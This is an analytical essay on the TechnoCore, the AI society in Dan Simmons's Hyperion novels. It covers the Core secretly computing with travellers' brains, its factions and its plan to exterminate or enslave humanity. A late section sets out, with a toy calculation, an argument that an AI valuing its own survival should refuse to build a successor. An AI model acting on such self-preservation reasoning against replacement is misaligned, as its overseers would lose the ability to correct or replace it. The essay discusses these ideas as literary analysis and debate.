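# The TechnoCore in Dan Simmons's Hyperion novels: artificial intelligences that run on human minds

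## What are the Hyperion novels, and what is the TechnoCore in them?

The TechnoCore, or Core, is a society of artificial intelligences in four science fiction novels by the American writer Dan Simmons: *Hyperion* (1989), *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997). Its members broke away from human control centuries before the story begins but remained allies, providing human civilisation's transport and advising its government. They also have secret aims. Readers gradually learn that the Core uses human brains for computing without their owners' knowledge, and that it hopes to build a mind with the powers of a god.

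Simmons (1948–2026) taught elementary school in the 1970s and 1980s, and the universe of the novels began as a long tale that he told his pupils in instalments. He published one piece of it, the short story "Remembering Siri", in 1983, and later put it into *Hyperion* almost word for word. Readers at first thought of him as a horror writer, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Simmons, Dan*, but *Hyperion* changed that. It won the Hugo and Locus awards, two of the main prizes in the genre, and its sequel won the Locus and the British Science Fiction Association's award.

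Simmons thought of the four books as two stories. In an introduction to a later work, "Orphans of the Helix", he explained that each story had come out in two volumes because of "the realities of publishing". So *Hyperion* stops with its travellers still walking towards their destination and almost nothing resolved. *Die Hyperion-Gesänge* (2013), a German edition, puts the first two novels back together in a single volume of 1,408 pages. *Endymion*, which begins the second story, was published six years after *The Fall of Hyperion* and is set nearly three centuries later. In this second story, Simmons gives a different account of what the Core is and how it lives.

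The titles come from the English Romantic poet John Keats, whose two unfinished Hyperion poems describe the Olympians displacing the Titans, the old gods of Greek myth (Webb 2019, *The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons*). Readers can guess early on that humans might be the Titans in Simmons's novels.

### The Web, the farcasters and the datasphere

The first two novels take place in the twenty-ninth century. A black hole has destroyed Earth (an accident, according to the official history), and its people have spread to other star systems. Most of them live under the Hegemony, an interstellar government with a Senate and a chief executive. Webb puts its territory at two hundred worlds and moons across a thousand light-years.

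Distances like that would normally break up a state. Humans in the novels have faster-than-light ships, but a journey that takes weeks or months on board can take years at home, a difference the characters call time-debt. In *Hyperion* (1989), a rescue fleet sets out for the planet Hyperion with a time-debt of more than three local years. Luxury liners avoid such routes and seldom let their passengers accumulate more than four or five months of time-debt.

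A farcaster is a portal that takes a person instantly from one planet to another. The worlds joined by farcasters make up the Web, and people who live there can visit another solar system for the afternoon. A rich enough person can own a house with every room on a different planet, connected by farcasters that look like ordinary doorways.

The Core gave humanity this technology and, according to Webb, operates it, though human crews still travel by ship to build the portals on new worlds. The Hegemony also uses farcasters to take possession of worlds. One tale in *Hyperion* is about a crew building a portal on Maui-Covenant, an ocean world where the farcaster will let in crowds of tourists from the Web and, as some islanders see it, destroy the place they know. A crewman sabotages the portal, the islanders revolt, and the Hegemony's military wrecks the planet's ecology while putting the revolt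 down.

The Hegemony's military depends on farcaster portals as much as tourists do. In the prologue of *Hyperion*, an enemy fleet is approaching the planet Hyperion, which lies outside the Web. The Hegemony can't bring in enough force to resist unless it hurriedly builds a military farcaster, at enormous expense. But building one may leave the Web open to attack elsewhere, or the enemy may capture the portal and use it to enter undefended cities on a hundred worlds.

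The other great convenience is the datasphere, the Web's information network, which people reach through implants or a small personal computer called a comlog. Early in the first novel, over dinner on a starship, a detective uses her comlog to enter the ship's own datasphere and is plainly unhappy with what she finds or fails to find. Politics depends on the same technology. Citizens take part in government through the All Thing, a real-time network. Shmoop's *The TechnoCore*, a study guide, quotes the novel's description of the All Thing as having "evolved a form of autonomy and consciousness all its own". Shmoop takes this to mean that the Core controls the All Thing. The line alone doesn't establish that, but it does raise the question of how much control citizens still have over the Hegemony's public life.

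Skilled intruders can enter the datasphere as if it were a place, which they call the datumplane. Shmoop compares it to the cyberspace of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. The same detective goes in with a hacker friend and feels the AIs above them, as if the two were "insects under elephants' feet".

### The pilgrimage to Hyperion

The enemy fleet belongs to the Ousters, a branch of humanity that left for deep space long ago and altered their bodies to live there. They seem to want Hyperion for its Time Tombs, huge structures that move backwards through time and now show signs of opening. The Shrike lives near the Tombs. It is a four-armed creature of blades and thorns, part machine and part living tissue, that can manipulate time and impales its victims on a steel tree. A church worships it, and according to legend it will grant a wish to one member of each party of pilgrims. But during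 his eleven years on the planet, the Hegemony's consul saw a dozen barges of pilgrims from other worlds leave for the Tombs, and none of the pilgrims came back.

The church picks seven people for a last pilgrimage:

- Lenar Hoyt, a Catholic priest who carries a cruciform, a cross-shaped parasite that revives its bearer after death
- Fedmahn Kassad, a soldier notorious for his conduct in an earlier war against the Ousters
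- Martin Silenus, a foul-mouthed poet old enough to have been born on Earth
- Sol Weintraub, a scholar whose daughter Rachel ages backwards and is now a baby a few weeks old
- Het Masteen, captain of the treeship (a living tree that flies between the stars) on which they travel
- Brawne Lamia, a private detective
- the Consul, that same former official, whose name Simmons withholds

On the way, the pilgrims tell one another why they have come, in the manner of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, and these tales make up most of *Hyperion*. The detective's and the Consul's tales have the most to do with the Core.

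### What the public believes about the Core

An ordinary citizen of the Web knows very little about the Core. Shmoop quotes the fifth chapter of *Hyperion*, where the AIs "had peacefully seceded from human control more than three centuries ago", and admits it isn't sure what that means. A citizen might well be unsure too, but may have little reason to ask, since the secession was long ago and peaceful, and the farcasters work.

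The Core's official role is to advise the Hegemony's government. Its representative, Councillor Albedo, sits with the Hegemony's leaders and gives them the Core's forecasts. According to Shmoop, the Core can predict 98.9995 per cent of human events up to two centuries ahead, with the planet Hyperion as the exception. Critics tend to describe the Core as more powerful than a citizen would. Shmoop describes it as having powerful influence over the government, while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the AIs as running the empire. Based on the first novel, "influence" seems the safer word, since the head of government still makes the decisions, including some that the Core would not have chosen. But she has the Core's forecasts in front of her when she makes them, and her fleets can reach a battle in time only if the Core's portals work.

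People meet the Core's members in virtual realities, but no human knows where the machines that run them are. More people should worry about this, because a government that wanted to inspect the Core or switch it off would not know where to send its engineers.

The public's fear of artificial beings centers on those that look human, and the Hegemony has outlawed androids but has no comparable law against the Core. *Liminal Monster and the Conflict Between Human and Machine* (Auramo, 2013), a study of the first two novels, quotes an exchange from *The Fall of Hyperion* in which a government aide asks a cybrid why people distrust cybrids. The cybrid blames "the Frankenstein monster syndrome", a fear of anything in human form that isn't completely human, and supposes that this was the real reason for the ban on androids.

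### The characters who find out more

A cybrid is a human body grown from human genetic material and controlled by an intelligence in the Core, so its body and mind are in different places. Auramo treats cybrids as much the same as androids, robots that look like people, which misses this odd separation and makes cybrids sound more mechanical than they are. Some cybrids come from a Core project that reconstructs the personalities of the dead, including Ezra Pound and John Keats. The novels have two cybrids modelled on Keats.

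The first is called Johnny. He is Brawne Lamia's client in the detective's tale and soon becomes her lover. They break into the Core through the datumplane to learn what its members want with him. Assassins kill his body, but his personality survives in an implant in Lamia's skull, and she sets off on the pilgrimage pregnant with his child.

The second Keats calls himself Joseph Severn, after the friend who nursed the real poet through his last illness, and narrates much of *The Fall of Hyperion*. Severn dreams what is happening to the pilgrims on distant Hyperion and reports his dreams to Meina Gladstone, the chief executive of the Hegemony, who could not get this information by portal or transmitter. Gladstone, whom the press often compares to Lincoln and Churchill, is the central politician in the first two books. She must decide how to respond once she understands what the Core has been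 doing.

Much of that understanding comes from Ummon, an AI whom Lamia and Johnny meet inside the Core. Like the Chinese Zen master whose name he shares, he talks in riddles, which Johnny has to interpret for Lamia. Simmons prints Ummon's speech between square brackets and breaks it up with slashes. He tells them more about the Core's history and quarrels than anyone before him, then kills Johnny, this time permanently.

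Nearly everything the first two novels disclose about the Core's inner workings reaches the human characters through Ummon, Albedo, or one of the two Keats cybrids. Ummon and Albedo belong to the Core, and the Core made both cybrids. Ummon also takes a side in the Core's disputes. This left Simmons plenty of room to say later that somebody had been lying or mistaken.

Aenea, the daughter of Lamia and Johnny, is the central figure of the last two novels. She travels forward to a time when the farcasters are gone and the Pax, a state run by the Catholic Church, rules most human worlds. The Pax regards her as a threat, and Raul Endymion, a former soldier, takes the job of protecting her. She grows up to be a teacher whom many people treat as a messiah. Because her father is a cybrid, she has her own connection to the Core, and she contradicts much of what earlier characters believed about it.

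### How the account changes

Webb's article covers only the first two novels and ends with the destruction of the TechnoCore. That is a fair reading of *The Fall of Hyperion*, but *Endymion* overturns it. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the later two novels turn the whole earlier story into a shell game, in which the godlike players were themselves pieces in a larger game. Simmons could explain the change within the story, because the poet Silenus has written up the events of the first two books as an epic, the *Cantos*. Characters in the later books can dispute this version of their history, since a poet may have got things wrong.

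Some of the revisions are small. The prologue of *Hyperion* has interstellar messages arriving as bursts of decaying tachyons (hypothetical particles that travel faster than light), whereas the later books route them through the Void Which Binds, a medium beneath ordinary space. Others change what the Core is. The main disclosures come in roughly this order:

1. *Hyperion*: the Core has factions, and it is trying to build an Ultimate Intelligence.
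2. *Hyperion*: elements of the Core, with human accomplices, planned the destruction of Earth.
3. *The Fall of Hyperion*: two Ultimate Intelligences, one descended from machines and one from humanity, are at war in the future.
4. *The Fall of Hyperion*: the fleets attacking the Web belong to the Core and not to the Ousters.
5. *The Fall of Hyperion*: the Core lives in the farcaster network and computes with the brains of the people who use it.
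6. *Endymion*: the Core has outlived the farcasters.
7. *The Rise of Endymion*: the cruciform gives the Core another way to use human minds.

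## How does the TechnoCore compute with human brains?

In *The Fall of Hyperion*, the Core uses a traveller's brain to compute during the moment the person spends inside the farcaster network, between portals. The traveller then arrives on another planet and carries on as usual.

Nobody in the novel sees the Core compute with human brains. Late in the war, Gladstone asks Councillor Albedo where the Core keeps its hardware, but she learns the answer from Severn, the second Keats cybrid. The Core has diverted him to a copy of Old Earth to stop him talking to her, and he is dying of tuberculosis in the room in Rome where the historical Keats died. His mind enters the megasphere, the larger network beyond the human datasphere, and finds Ummon. According to Krekeler's scene-by-scene summary, Severn discovers there that the Core exists between the portals and uses people's "intelligence and energy"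 while they are inside.

Severn passes this on to Gladstone in a dream. She takes two of her commanders to a world where she hopes the Core can't hear them, and tells them. One draws a pistol on her and says she is mad, and the other kills him. (The man with the pistol had a point. She was about to destroy her civilisation's transport because of something a dying poet had told her in her sleep, and this bothered her too.)

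### The mechanism, and who vouches for it

Put in order, the disclosure goes like this:

1. A farcaster carries the traveller through the medium called the Void Which Binds.
2. The Core's intelligences live in the network that runs through this medium, between one portal and the next, and not on any planet.
3. A traveller's brain is therefore within the Core's reach for as long as the crossing lasts.
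4. During the crossing, the Core uses the traveller's neurons for its own calculations.
5. The traveller comes out at the other end, apparently unharmed.

Ummon is the only Core insider in this chain, and it isn't clear how much of the claim about neurons he states outright. Krekeler credits the discovery to Severn, which would fit Ummon's fondness for riddles. In the passage Auramo quotes on the Core's hold over humanity, Ummon describes dependence, saying the Core enslaved people with "devices you could neither build nor understand". The claim about neurons is therefore best read as Severn's conclusion from what Ummon told him.

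Ummon has a motive for helping humans because he expects the Ultimate Intelligence to consume him if the Core ever completes it, and he may want them to obstruct the project. The same motive could also lead him to exaggerate. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, the later novels reveal that the being who first described the Ultimate Intelligence was lying most of the time.

In a speech that Auramo quotes, Gladstone says that the Core has no more use for the Web, and that two of its factions, the Volatiles and the Ultimates, will keep "a few million slaves penned underground" on nine worlds with ancient labyrinths. They will use the captives' synapses (the junctions between neurons) for whatever computing they still need, while the cruciform keeps the captives alive. Gladstone names the factions behind this future plan, but Krekeler's summary attributes the present-day use of travellers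 only to the Core as a whole. The computing probably serves the effort to build the Ultimate Intelligence, which is the Core's largest project and the Ultimates' obsession, but this is an inference from what the factions want.

The novel confirms part of this story. When Gladstone has the farcasters destroyed, the ships attacking the Web turn out to be empty, the invasion stops, and Severn's surviving personality watches the datasphere collapse. This is good evidence that the Core's forces depended on the network, though the Core itself survives into the later books. It isn't evidence that the Core ran on human neurons, because the ships would have stopped in the same way if the Core had lived between the portals and never used a human brain.

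The Shrike shows the priest Paul Duré a labyrinth packed with hundreds of thousands of corpses, and Auramo takes this as a vision of people whom the machines will use as "organic hard drives". The phrase is slightly inaccurate, because a hard drive stores data and Gladstone is talking about computation, and corpses could do neither. In the Shrike's palace, Brawne Lamia finds tier upon tier of unconscious people with cables running into their skulls. One is Martin Silenus, who has been feeling himself impaled on the steel tree the whole time, so in this world a machine can write an entire false experience into a brain. Nobody says that the sleepers are computing anything, though Auramo reads them as a foretaste of the labyrinths.

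The novel doesn't explain how the Core loads a problem into a traveller's neurons, how it gets the answer back, or whether the crossing harms the traveller. Severn's discovery is only about the portals, and the novel doesn't explain why the Core would need them when so many citizens have implants that connect them to the datasphere all day. If the implants gave the same access, the Core could use those brains around the clock.

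Travellers don't notice the Core using their brains because the crossing seems to take no time. No human engineer understands the portals well enough to discover that they do anything besides transport people. Anyone searching for the Core would look for machines in some hidden place, and would probably travel there by farcaster, which would let the Core use their brain too.

### How much computing would this give the Core?

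The novel gives no figure for the computing power that the Core gains, but a rough estimate is possible. The number of brains at work at any instant is the number of crossings per second multiplied by the length of a crossing in seconds. That requires four inputs:

- Population: 150 billion, the figure in Krekeler's summary. In *Hyperion*, Silenus's publisher gives "more than a hundred billion", but that conversation takes place more than two centuries earlier.
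- Crossings: one per person per day. This is an assumption. HiLobrow's *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (8)* (2024) describes citizens using farcasters for daily trips to work or to see friends, as people use the subway, and a commuter needs two crossings just to get home again. Silenus, whose house has thirty-eight rooms on thirty-six worlds, could make a dozen before breakfast. Other people presumably stay put.
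- Time lent per crossing: one millisecond. This is a pure assumption.
- Power of a brain: 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is an assumption too, and a shaky one. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on how much computing matches a human brain, thought 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough, but his range of plausible values ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

A day's 150 billion crossings, at a millisecond each, add up to 150 million brain-seconds. That equals about 1,700 brains working without a pause for all 86,400 seconds of the day. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, they would supply about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

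That is roughly the speed of El Capitan, the American machine at the top of the November 2025 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The comparison overstates the Core's power, because supercomputer rankings measure high-precision arithmetic, which a brain doesn't do. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that AI uses. By that measure, all of human civilisation lends the Core the equivalent of 1,700 such chips, fewer than a modest data centre can hold. A traveller who crosses once a day for eighty years lends the Core less than thirty seconds of brain time in total.

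According to the novel, the Web has more than 73 million portals. If each person crosses once a day, someone passes through each portal every 42 seconds, which is light traffic for a public doorway. Even if one person passed through every portal each second, day and night, the Core would have 73,000 brains at any instant, each still for only a millisecond.

The crossing time matters far more, and Krekeler's summary gives conflicting evidence about it. When the farcasters go down, thousands of people die in transit or lose limbs. The number of people between portals at that moment should equal the number of brains in use, so "thousands" implies a crossing of about a few milliseconds. This check is loose, because the figure includes people who were only halfway through the doorway, and many others had presumably stopped to listen to Gladstone's speech. But the summary also says that a warship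 sets off its weapon in "the nanosecond" between two portals. If a crossing lasts a nanosecond, all 150 billion travellers together give the Core two and a half minutes of one brain's time per day.

| Case | Brains at work at once | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing a day, one nanosecond each | 0.0017 | 1.7 × 10¹² |
| One crossing a day, one millisecond each | 1,700 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
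| Every portal passing one person a second, one millisecond each | 73,000 | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three million captives, used continuously | 3 million | 3 × 10²¹ |
| All 150 billion people, used continuously | 150 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

This estimate takes Gladstone's "few million slaves" to mean three million captives. If the Core used their brains all day, it would get over 1,700 times as much computing from them as it gets from the entire Web at a millisecond per crossing. The ratio doesn't depend on the computing power of a single brain, so Carlsmith's wide range for that figure doesn't affect it.

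So the Core's plan to destroy the Web makes more sense than it first seems to. On these assumptions, it would lose very little and gain a great deal by destroying 150 billion processors to keep a few million.

The same arithmetic creates a problem for the plot, because the Core could have matched the computing it got from the whole Web with about 1,700 kidnapped people, at any time in the past few centuries. Computing alone can't have been the reason to build seventy-three million portals. The Web also gave the Core a place to live and a civilisation that couldn't do without it, and using people's brains undetectably was safer than holding captives.

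For the Web to match three million captives, each crossing would have to yield about 1.7 seconds of brain time. People would notice if every doorway took two seconds, unless time runs differently inside. That is plausible in a story with Time Tombs and the Shrike, but the travellers' brains would still have biological limits. Matching continuous access to everyone would take a full day of thinking per crossing, during which each brain would burn about 400 kilocalories, leaving the travellers hungry when they came out.

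### Why would advanced machines want neurons?

The best argument for using neurons is that they need little energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 1,700 of them need about 35 kilowatts, while the supercomputer El Capitan draws around 30 megawatts. Humans also feed themselves, heal and raise their own replacements, so the Core doesn't have to power or maintain the brains it uses.

But the advantage is smaller against specialized hardware. An H100 uses about 700 watts, only thirty-five times as much as a brain for the same nominal number of operations. Physics allows far greater efficiency than either achieves. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at body temperature 20 watts would be enough for nearly 10²² erasures a second. That is millions of times the number of operations assumed here for a brain, although an operation and an erasure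 aren't quite the same thing. Neurons are very efficient compared with the chips of the 2020s, but they are unlikely to be the best option for a society that has had centuries to improve its own hardware and can build portals between stars.

The TechnoCore may also use brains for their parallelism. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, all able to work at once, and it stores memories in the same connections that do the processing, so it needs little effort to move data around. But neurons are much slower than computer chips. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, and its signals travel at about 100 metres a second in the fastest fibres, whereas a chip goes through billions of cycles a second.

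This slowness is a particular problem for the Core. A single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond. If a crossing also lasts a millisecond, each neuron can fire only once before the traveller leaves, and if it lasts a nanosecond, no neuron has time to fire. Even with a millisecond, the Core would have to load its problem into the brain, let the neurons take a single step, read the result and transfer it to the next traveller, whose brain is wired completely differently. Almost all the work would be loading and unloading.

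Being able to read and write brains would also make it unnecessary for the Core to borrow them. To use a traveler's brain this way, the Core would need to know its wiring in enormous detail, which is most of what it needs to copy the brain and run the copy on its own machines for as long as it likes. The Core can already do something close to this. One of its two Keats personalities fits into the implant in Lamia's skull, and by the end of *The Fall of Hyperion* the other is living in the computer of the Consul's ship.

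In the scheme that Gladstone describes, the Core wants bulk processing. A defender of Simmons could argue that it wants something copies don't have, such as creativity or feeling. Some support for this reading comes from Ummon, who says that the Core removed Johnny because it couldn't understand him, and from Sol Weintraub, who comes to think that a machine god would never understand empathy. But a millisecond is too short to have an idea or a feeling. The labyrinth plan fits this reading even worse, because in Krekeler's summary the cruciform leaves its captives dull and listless, which would surely make them a poor source of creativity.

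The premise works better as an image of exploitation than as engineering. To make the engineering plausible, a reader has to assume that farcasters affect time somehow, or that neurons have some ability the novel never names.

### Living neurons as hardware

Real researchers have started to compute with living neurons, on a tiny scale and with cells they grow for the purpose. The best-known experiment appears in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022), by Brett Kagan and colleagues, most of them at the Melbourne company Cortical Labs. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected it to a simplified version of the video game Pong.

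The chip stimulated one region of the culture, indicating where the ball was by which electrode was active and how fast it pulsed. Activity in two other regions moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a short, regular burst of stimulation. When it missed, they received several seconds of random noise. Kagan's team worked from the theory that neurons change their behaviour to make their input more predictable, so the cells should learn to hit the ball to avoid the noise. Within five minutes of play, the cultures' rallies were getting longer. Cultures that played without this feedback didn't improve.

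The neurons still played Pong badly. The word "sentience" in the paper's title also annoyed many neuroscientists, and Fuat Balci and colleagues published an objection in the same journal the next year. The finding that the neurons learned is more solid than the claim that they were sentient.

In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling a computer built around such cultures, the CL1, for about $35,000. It contains several hundred thousand human neurons and a life-support system that can keep them alive for up to six months. The same year, Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues compared cultures playing Pong with standard learning algorithms. Given the same small amount of practice, the cultures improved more. Software can play millions of games in the time a culture takes to play a few dozen, so this advantage is limited. In early 2026 Cortical Labs showed about 200,000 neurons playing the shooting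 game *Doom*. They played better than random firing would but much worse than a competent person. Conventional software turned the game into electrical pulses and the cells' activity into moves, which makes it hard to tell how much of the skill came from the cells.

Hongwei Cai and colleagues at Indiana University tried a method closer to what the Core would need. In *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence* (2023), they used a brain organoid, a small ball of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, without trying to understand its wiring. They turned recordings of eight speakers' vowels into electrical pulses, sent these into the tissue and trained an ordinary program to identify the speaker from the tissue's response. After two days of training, the system was right about 78 per cent of the time.

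This offers a way around not knowing how a stranger's brain is wired, since the user treats the tissue as a black box. But the program has to learn how one particular piece of tissue responds, which took days in Indiana, and the Core has to use a new brain every time. Even the Pong cultures took minutes to learn, hundreds of thousands of times longer than a millisecond crossing. They also had about one hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain and nothing else to do, whereas a traveller's brain is already busy. The traveller's brain would also retain anything the Core taught it during the crossing.

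### *The Matrix* and "Goliath"

*The Matrix* (1999), a film by Lana and Lilly Wachowski released nine years after *The Fall of Hyperion*, is now the best-known story about machines that live off human bodies. Its machines keep people in pods and feed their brains a simulation of ordinary life. Morpheus, holding up a battery, tells the hero that the machines use humans as a source of power.

The human power plants in The Matrix make less physical sense than the Core's scheme. A resting body gives off about 100 watts of heat, all of which comes from food, so the machines would get more energy by burning the food. Morpheus adds that the machines also use a form of fusion, but then they wouldn't need the humans. The Core takes computing power from people, which is hard to get elsewhere, or at least was in 1990.

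The victims in the two stories also live in opposite conditions. The people in The Matrix's pods have never moved, and a false world keeps them from finding out. Citizens of the Web live real lives on real planets, and the Core uses their brains only for an instant each time they choose to walk through a farcaster door. The pods more closely resemble the Shrike's palace, where rows of sleepers with cables in their skulls feel a torment that is happening somewhere else. This striking resemblance doesn't show that the Wachowskis had read Simmons.

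Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath", written to promote the film and first published on its website, is closer to Simmons on the main point, because its machines use people as processors. The narrator, an unusually large man, notices time stuttering around him and learns that aliens are attacking the real Earth and damaging the system that runs his world. The machines wake him to fly a ship against them. He succeeds but can't get back, and the machines let him spend his last minutes of air in a simulation where those minutes feel like years. Gaiman's machines can therefore fit a long experience into a short time, which the Core would also need to do for its millisecond crossings to be of much use.

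"Goliath" is also the main evidence offered for a popular claim that the Wachowskis first wrote the humans in *The Matrix* as processors, and that the studio made them change it to batteries because audiences wouldn't understand. People who repeat this rarely name a draft, an interview or an executive, and without such a source it is a rumour. Gaiman may have been following an early script, or he may have noticed the problem with the batteries and fixed it himself.

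## What do the Stables, the Volatiles and the Ultimates want?

The Core's three main factions disagree about what to do with humanity and about the Ultimate Intelligence, the godlike mind the Core is trying to build. The Stables want to maintain the partnership with humans, the Volatiles want to exterminate humans, and the Ultimates care about little except the new mind. Most of this comes from two informants, Johnny in *Hyperion* and Ummon in *The Fall of Hyperion*, and their accounts don't quite match.

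### What Johnny tells Lamia

In the detective's tale, Johnny hires Lamia to find out who murdered him, and the most likely suspect is another AI. Neither of them can therefore believe for long in his early description of the Core, which makes it sound too orderly to have factions. He tells her that AI "families" are mostly labels that show where a trend in processing started, and when she asks about feuds and lovers' quarrels, he says there aren't any.

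He knows more after they break into the Core, and towards the end of the fifth chapter he describes three camps to her. The Stables think that humans and the Core need a degree of symbiosis. They have also promoted the Ultimate Intelligence project, partly because it is slow and they want "to delay until all variables can be factored".

The Volatiles drove the secession from human control. They believe humans are no longer useful and have become a danger, and they want to kill them all immediately. Johnny thinks they could do so within the Web, because the Core runs so much of the Hegemony's infrastructure.

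The Ultimates will keep humanity or discard it, depending on which helps the Ultimate Intelligence project. For a long time they sided with the Stables because they expected to learn something useful from rebuilding Old Earth and reconstructing dead poets. By the time Johnny explains this, they have begun to side with the Volatiles because of the planet Hyperion, where the Core's forecasts fail. According to Krekeler, the Ultimate Intelligence can't rule anywhere that contains such an unpredictable variable.

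Shmoop says the Ultimates don't care about humans either way, which is accurate but makes them sound harmless. As long as the Stables and the Volatiles disagree about whether humanity should survive, the Ultimates have the deciding vote, and they will cast it for reasons unrelated to humans.

### Ummon's version

Ummon is much harsher about his own side. In a passage Auramo quotes, he compares the Core to white settlers handing out smallpox blankets and to a slave owner on his plantation, and adds that the masters lost themselves in the arrangement too. He says the Volatiles want to end the symbiosis by "cutting out the parasite", meaning humankind. Johnny presents the Volatiles' position as the result of studying drawbacks and dangers, but Ummon makes it sound more like disgust.

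The two accounts differ most over the Ultimate Intelligence. Johnny says the Stables promoted the project, but Ummon, who sides with them, is terrified of it.

Both could be true. The project can't finish until the Core has accounted for every variable in the universe, so the Stables could use it to keep the Ultimates busy for centuries without ever facing a finished Ultimate Intelligence. But Ummon also reveals that the finished Ultimate Intelligence has sent information back from the future. Once the Stables knew that, they could no longer count on the project failing.

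| Faction | View of humanity | View of the Ultimate Intelligence | What it does in the first two novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stables | Worth keeping as partners | Useful as a delay (Johnny); a threat to their lives (Ummon) | Warn Gladstone in secret; Ummon tells Severn where the Core lives, and has Johnny killed |
| Volatiles | Useless and dangerous | Less urgent than getting rid of humans | Lead the secession; join the plan to destroy the Web |
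| Ultimates | Raw material for the project | The only thing that matters | Support the Stables for centuries, then join the Volatiles |

Some of the Core's worst acts, such as its part in destroying Old Earth, don't fit in the table because nobody says which faction committed them.

Johnny names three factions. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mistakenly counts two, one believing that the universe needs disorder to thrive and the other that it needs order, but this is a fair description of the sides in the war over Hyperion. The Ultimates and Volatiles want to remove the variable that spoils their forecasts, while Ummon says he has joined the part of the Core that accepts uncertainty for both AIs and humans. Despite their name, the Stables are therefore the side that favors disorder. They want to keep the partnership with humans stable, and by the second novel they can only do that by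 gambling on Hyperion, the one planet nobody can predict.

In *Flesh, Steel and Uncertain Words*, a study of how the novels imagine humanity's successors, Otero i Besolí (2024) calls the Core a hivemind with its own factions and goals. The novels give some support for "hivemind". When Martin Silenus's publisher sells the Core a single copy of his poem, she assumes that millions of AIs shared it the moment it arrived. But "society" describes the Core better, because its members don't share a will. Johnny has to break into the Core to learn what the others want, and Ummon expects to be killed by one group's great achievement.

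### Who killed Johnny?

Before Johnny hires Lamia, somebody attacks his cybrid body and cuts its link to the Core. Johnny comes back but has lost several days of memory. He thinks the killer meant to send him a message, but he can't tell what it was or who sent it.

The rest of the Core may not have considered this murder. Otero i Besolí quotes a line from *Hyperion* in which a cybrid is "merely another appendage, a remote" to the AIs that make it. On this view, the killer did little harm. The missing memories are more serious, and they count against Johnny's theory because anyone who wanted to frighten him would surely have wanted him to remember why.

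The better explanation is that the Core would lose control of the Keats cybrid if he went to Hyperion in person, though it made him partly in the hope that he would help solve the Hyperion problem. Johnny tells Lamia that the primitive dataspheres of colony worlds can exchange data with the Core but can't carry "a flow of consciousness". To live on Hyperion, he would have to leave the Core and fit his whole mind into a human body. He decides to do this, but gunmen kill the body before he can leave for Hyperion.

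So it looks as if somebody wanted to stop a runaway experiment. In *The Fall of Hyperion*, Ummon, who does more than any other AI to save humanity, says he ordered Johnny's killing because the cybrid had become too complicated to understand. A reader would naturally have suspected the Volatiles. Krekeler's summary doesn't make clear whether Ummon means the original attack or the gunmen.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that the Stables are the good faction, and also with their strategy. Ummon's group had urged Gladstone to risk everything on the Hyperion variable, so they had no obvious reason to keep a cybrid from going there. Perhaps they wanted humans on Hyperion but not a former member of the Core whose behaviour they couldn't forecast. That would fit Johnny's description of the Stables as putting off every decision until they have accounted for all the variables.

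The same caution may also explain the violent death of Lamia's father, a senator. Ummon tells her that "elements of the Core" killed him because he insisted on bringing Hyperion into the equation too early. By Johnny's account, "too early" is a typical Stable complaint. Ummon doesn't say which elements he means, and he may have a reason not to.

### Should an AI help to build its replacement?

Ummon's objection to the Ultimate Intelligence amounts to an argument that any AI in the Core could make:

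1. The finished mind will do everything the existing AIs do, only better.
2. It will want the data and energy that they live on.
3. Nothing guarantees that it will want to keep them.
4. So an AI that wants to go on existing shouldn't help to build it.

A weaker party can survive being outclassed. Economists point out that it can still gain from trade with a party that is better at everything, because the stronger party has limited time. But this protects the weaker party only if what it earns covers the cost of keeping it alive. Farm horses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but farmers got rid of them because hay cost too much. By Ummon's account, the Ultimate Intelligence would treat the AIs more as a resource to consume than as a trading partner.

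The third step looks easier to attack, since the builders could try to design a successor that valued them, though they would then be trying to control a mind cleverer than their own, as humans tried to do with the Core. The law professor Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that real AIs might hold back from improving themselves because they couldn't be sure that the improved version would share their goals. His argument is weaker for a society of AIs than for one AI acting alone, because even if all the Stables held back, the Ultimates would carry on building.

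The Ultimates also have a good reply to Ummon, which is that they don't mind dying. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI with a goal would try to preserve itself, because it can't pursue the goal if it's switched off. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, puts this more briefly by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. But the robot only needs to survive if nobody else will fetch the coffee. If a faster robot is already going to fetch it, a robot that cares only about the coffee being fetched should get out of the way.

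Some made-up numbers show how far apart this puts the two sides. Suppose an AI can achieve 1 unit of whatever it values by carrying on as it is, while a successor with the same values would achieve 1,000 and a successor with different values would achieve nothing. If the AI places no value on its own survival, it should build the successor whenever the chance of shared values is better than one in a thousand. If it values its survival at 2,000 units, it should never build the successor, because even certain success would bring only 1,000. (A successor with different values might do worse than nothing, which would make both kinds of AI more careful.)

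Ummon and the Ultimates could therefore agree on every fact about the Ultimate Intelligence and still disagree about whether to build it. The Ultimates don't have to sacrifice anything they care about, since the new mind is their goal.

The debate resembles one in Keats's "Hyperion", where the fallen Titans discuss the gods who have replaced them. Oceanus, god of the sea, tells them to accept their replacement: "So on our heels a fresh perfection treads". The giant Enceladus wants to fight. The Ultimates take Oceanus's side, though they haven't yet been replaced. Ummon would rather fight, but refusing to help won't save him if the others can finish the project without him. His group goes to Gladstone because he needs somebody who can stop it.

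### Real models facing replacement

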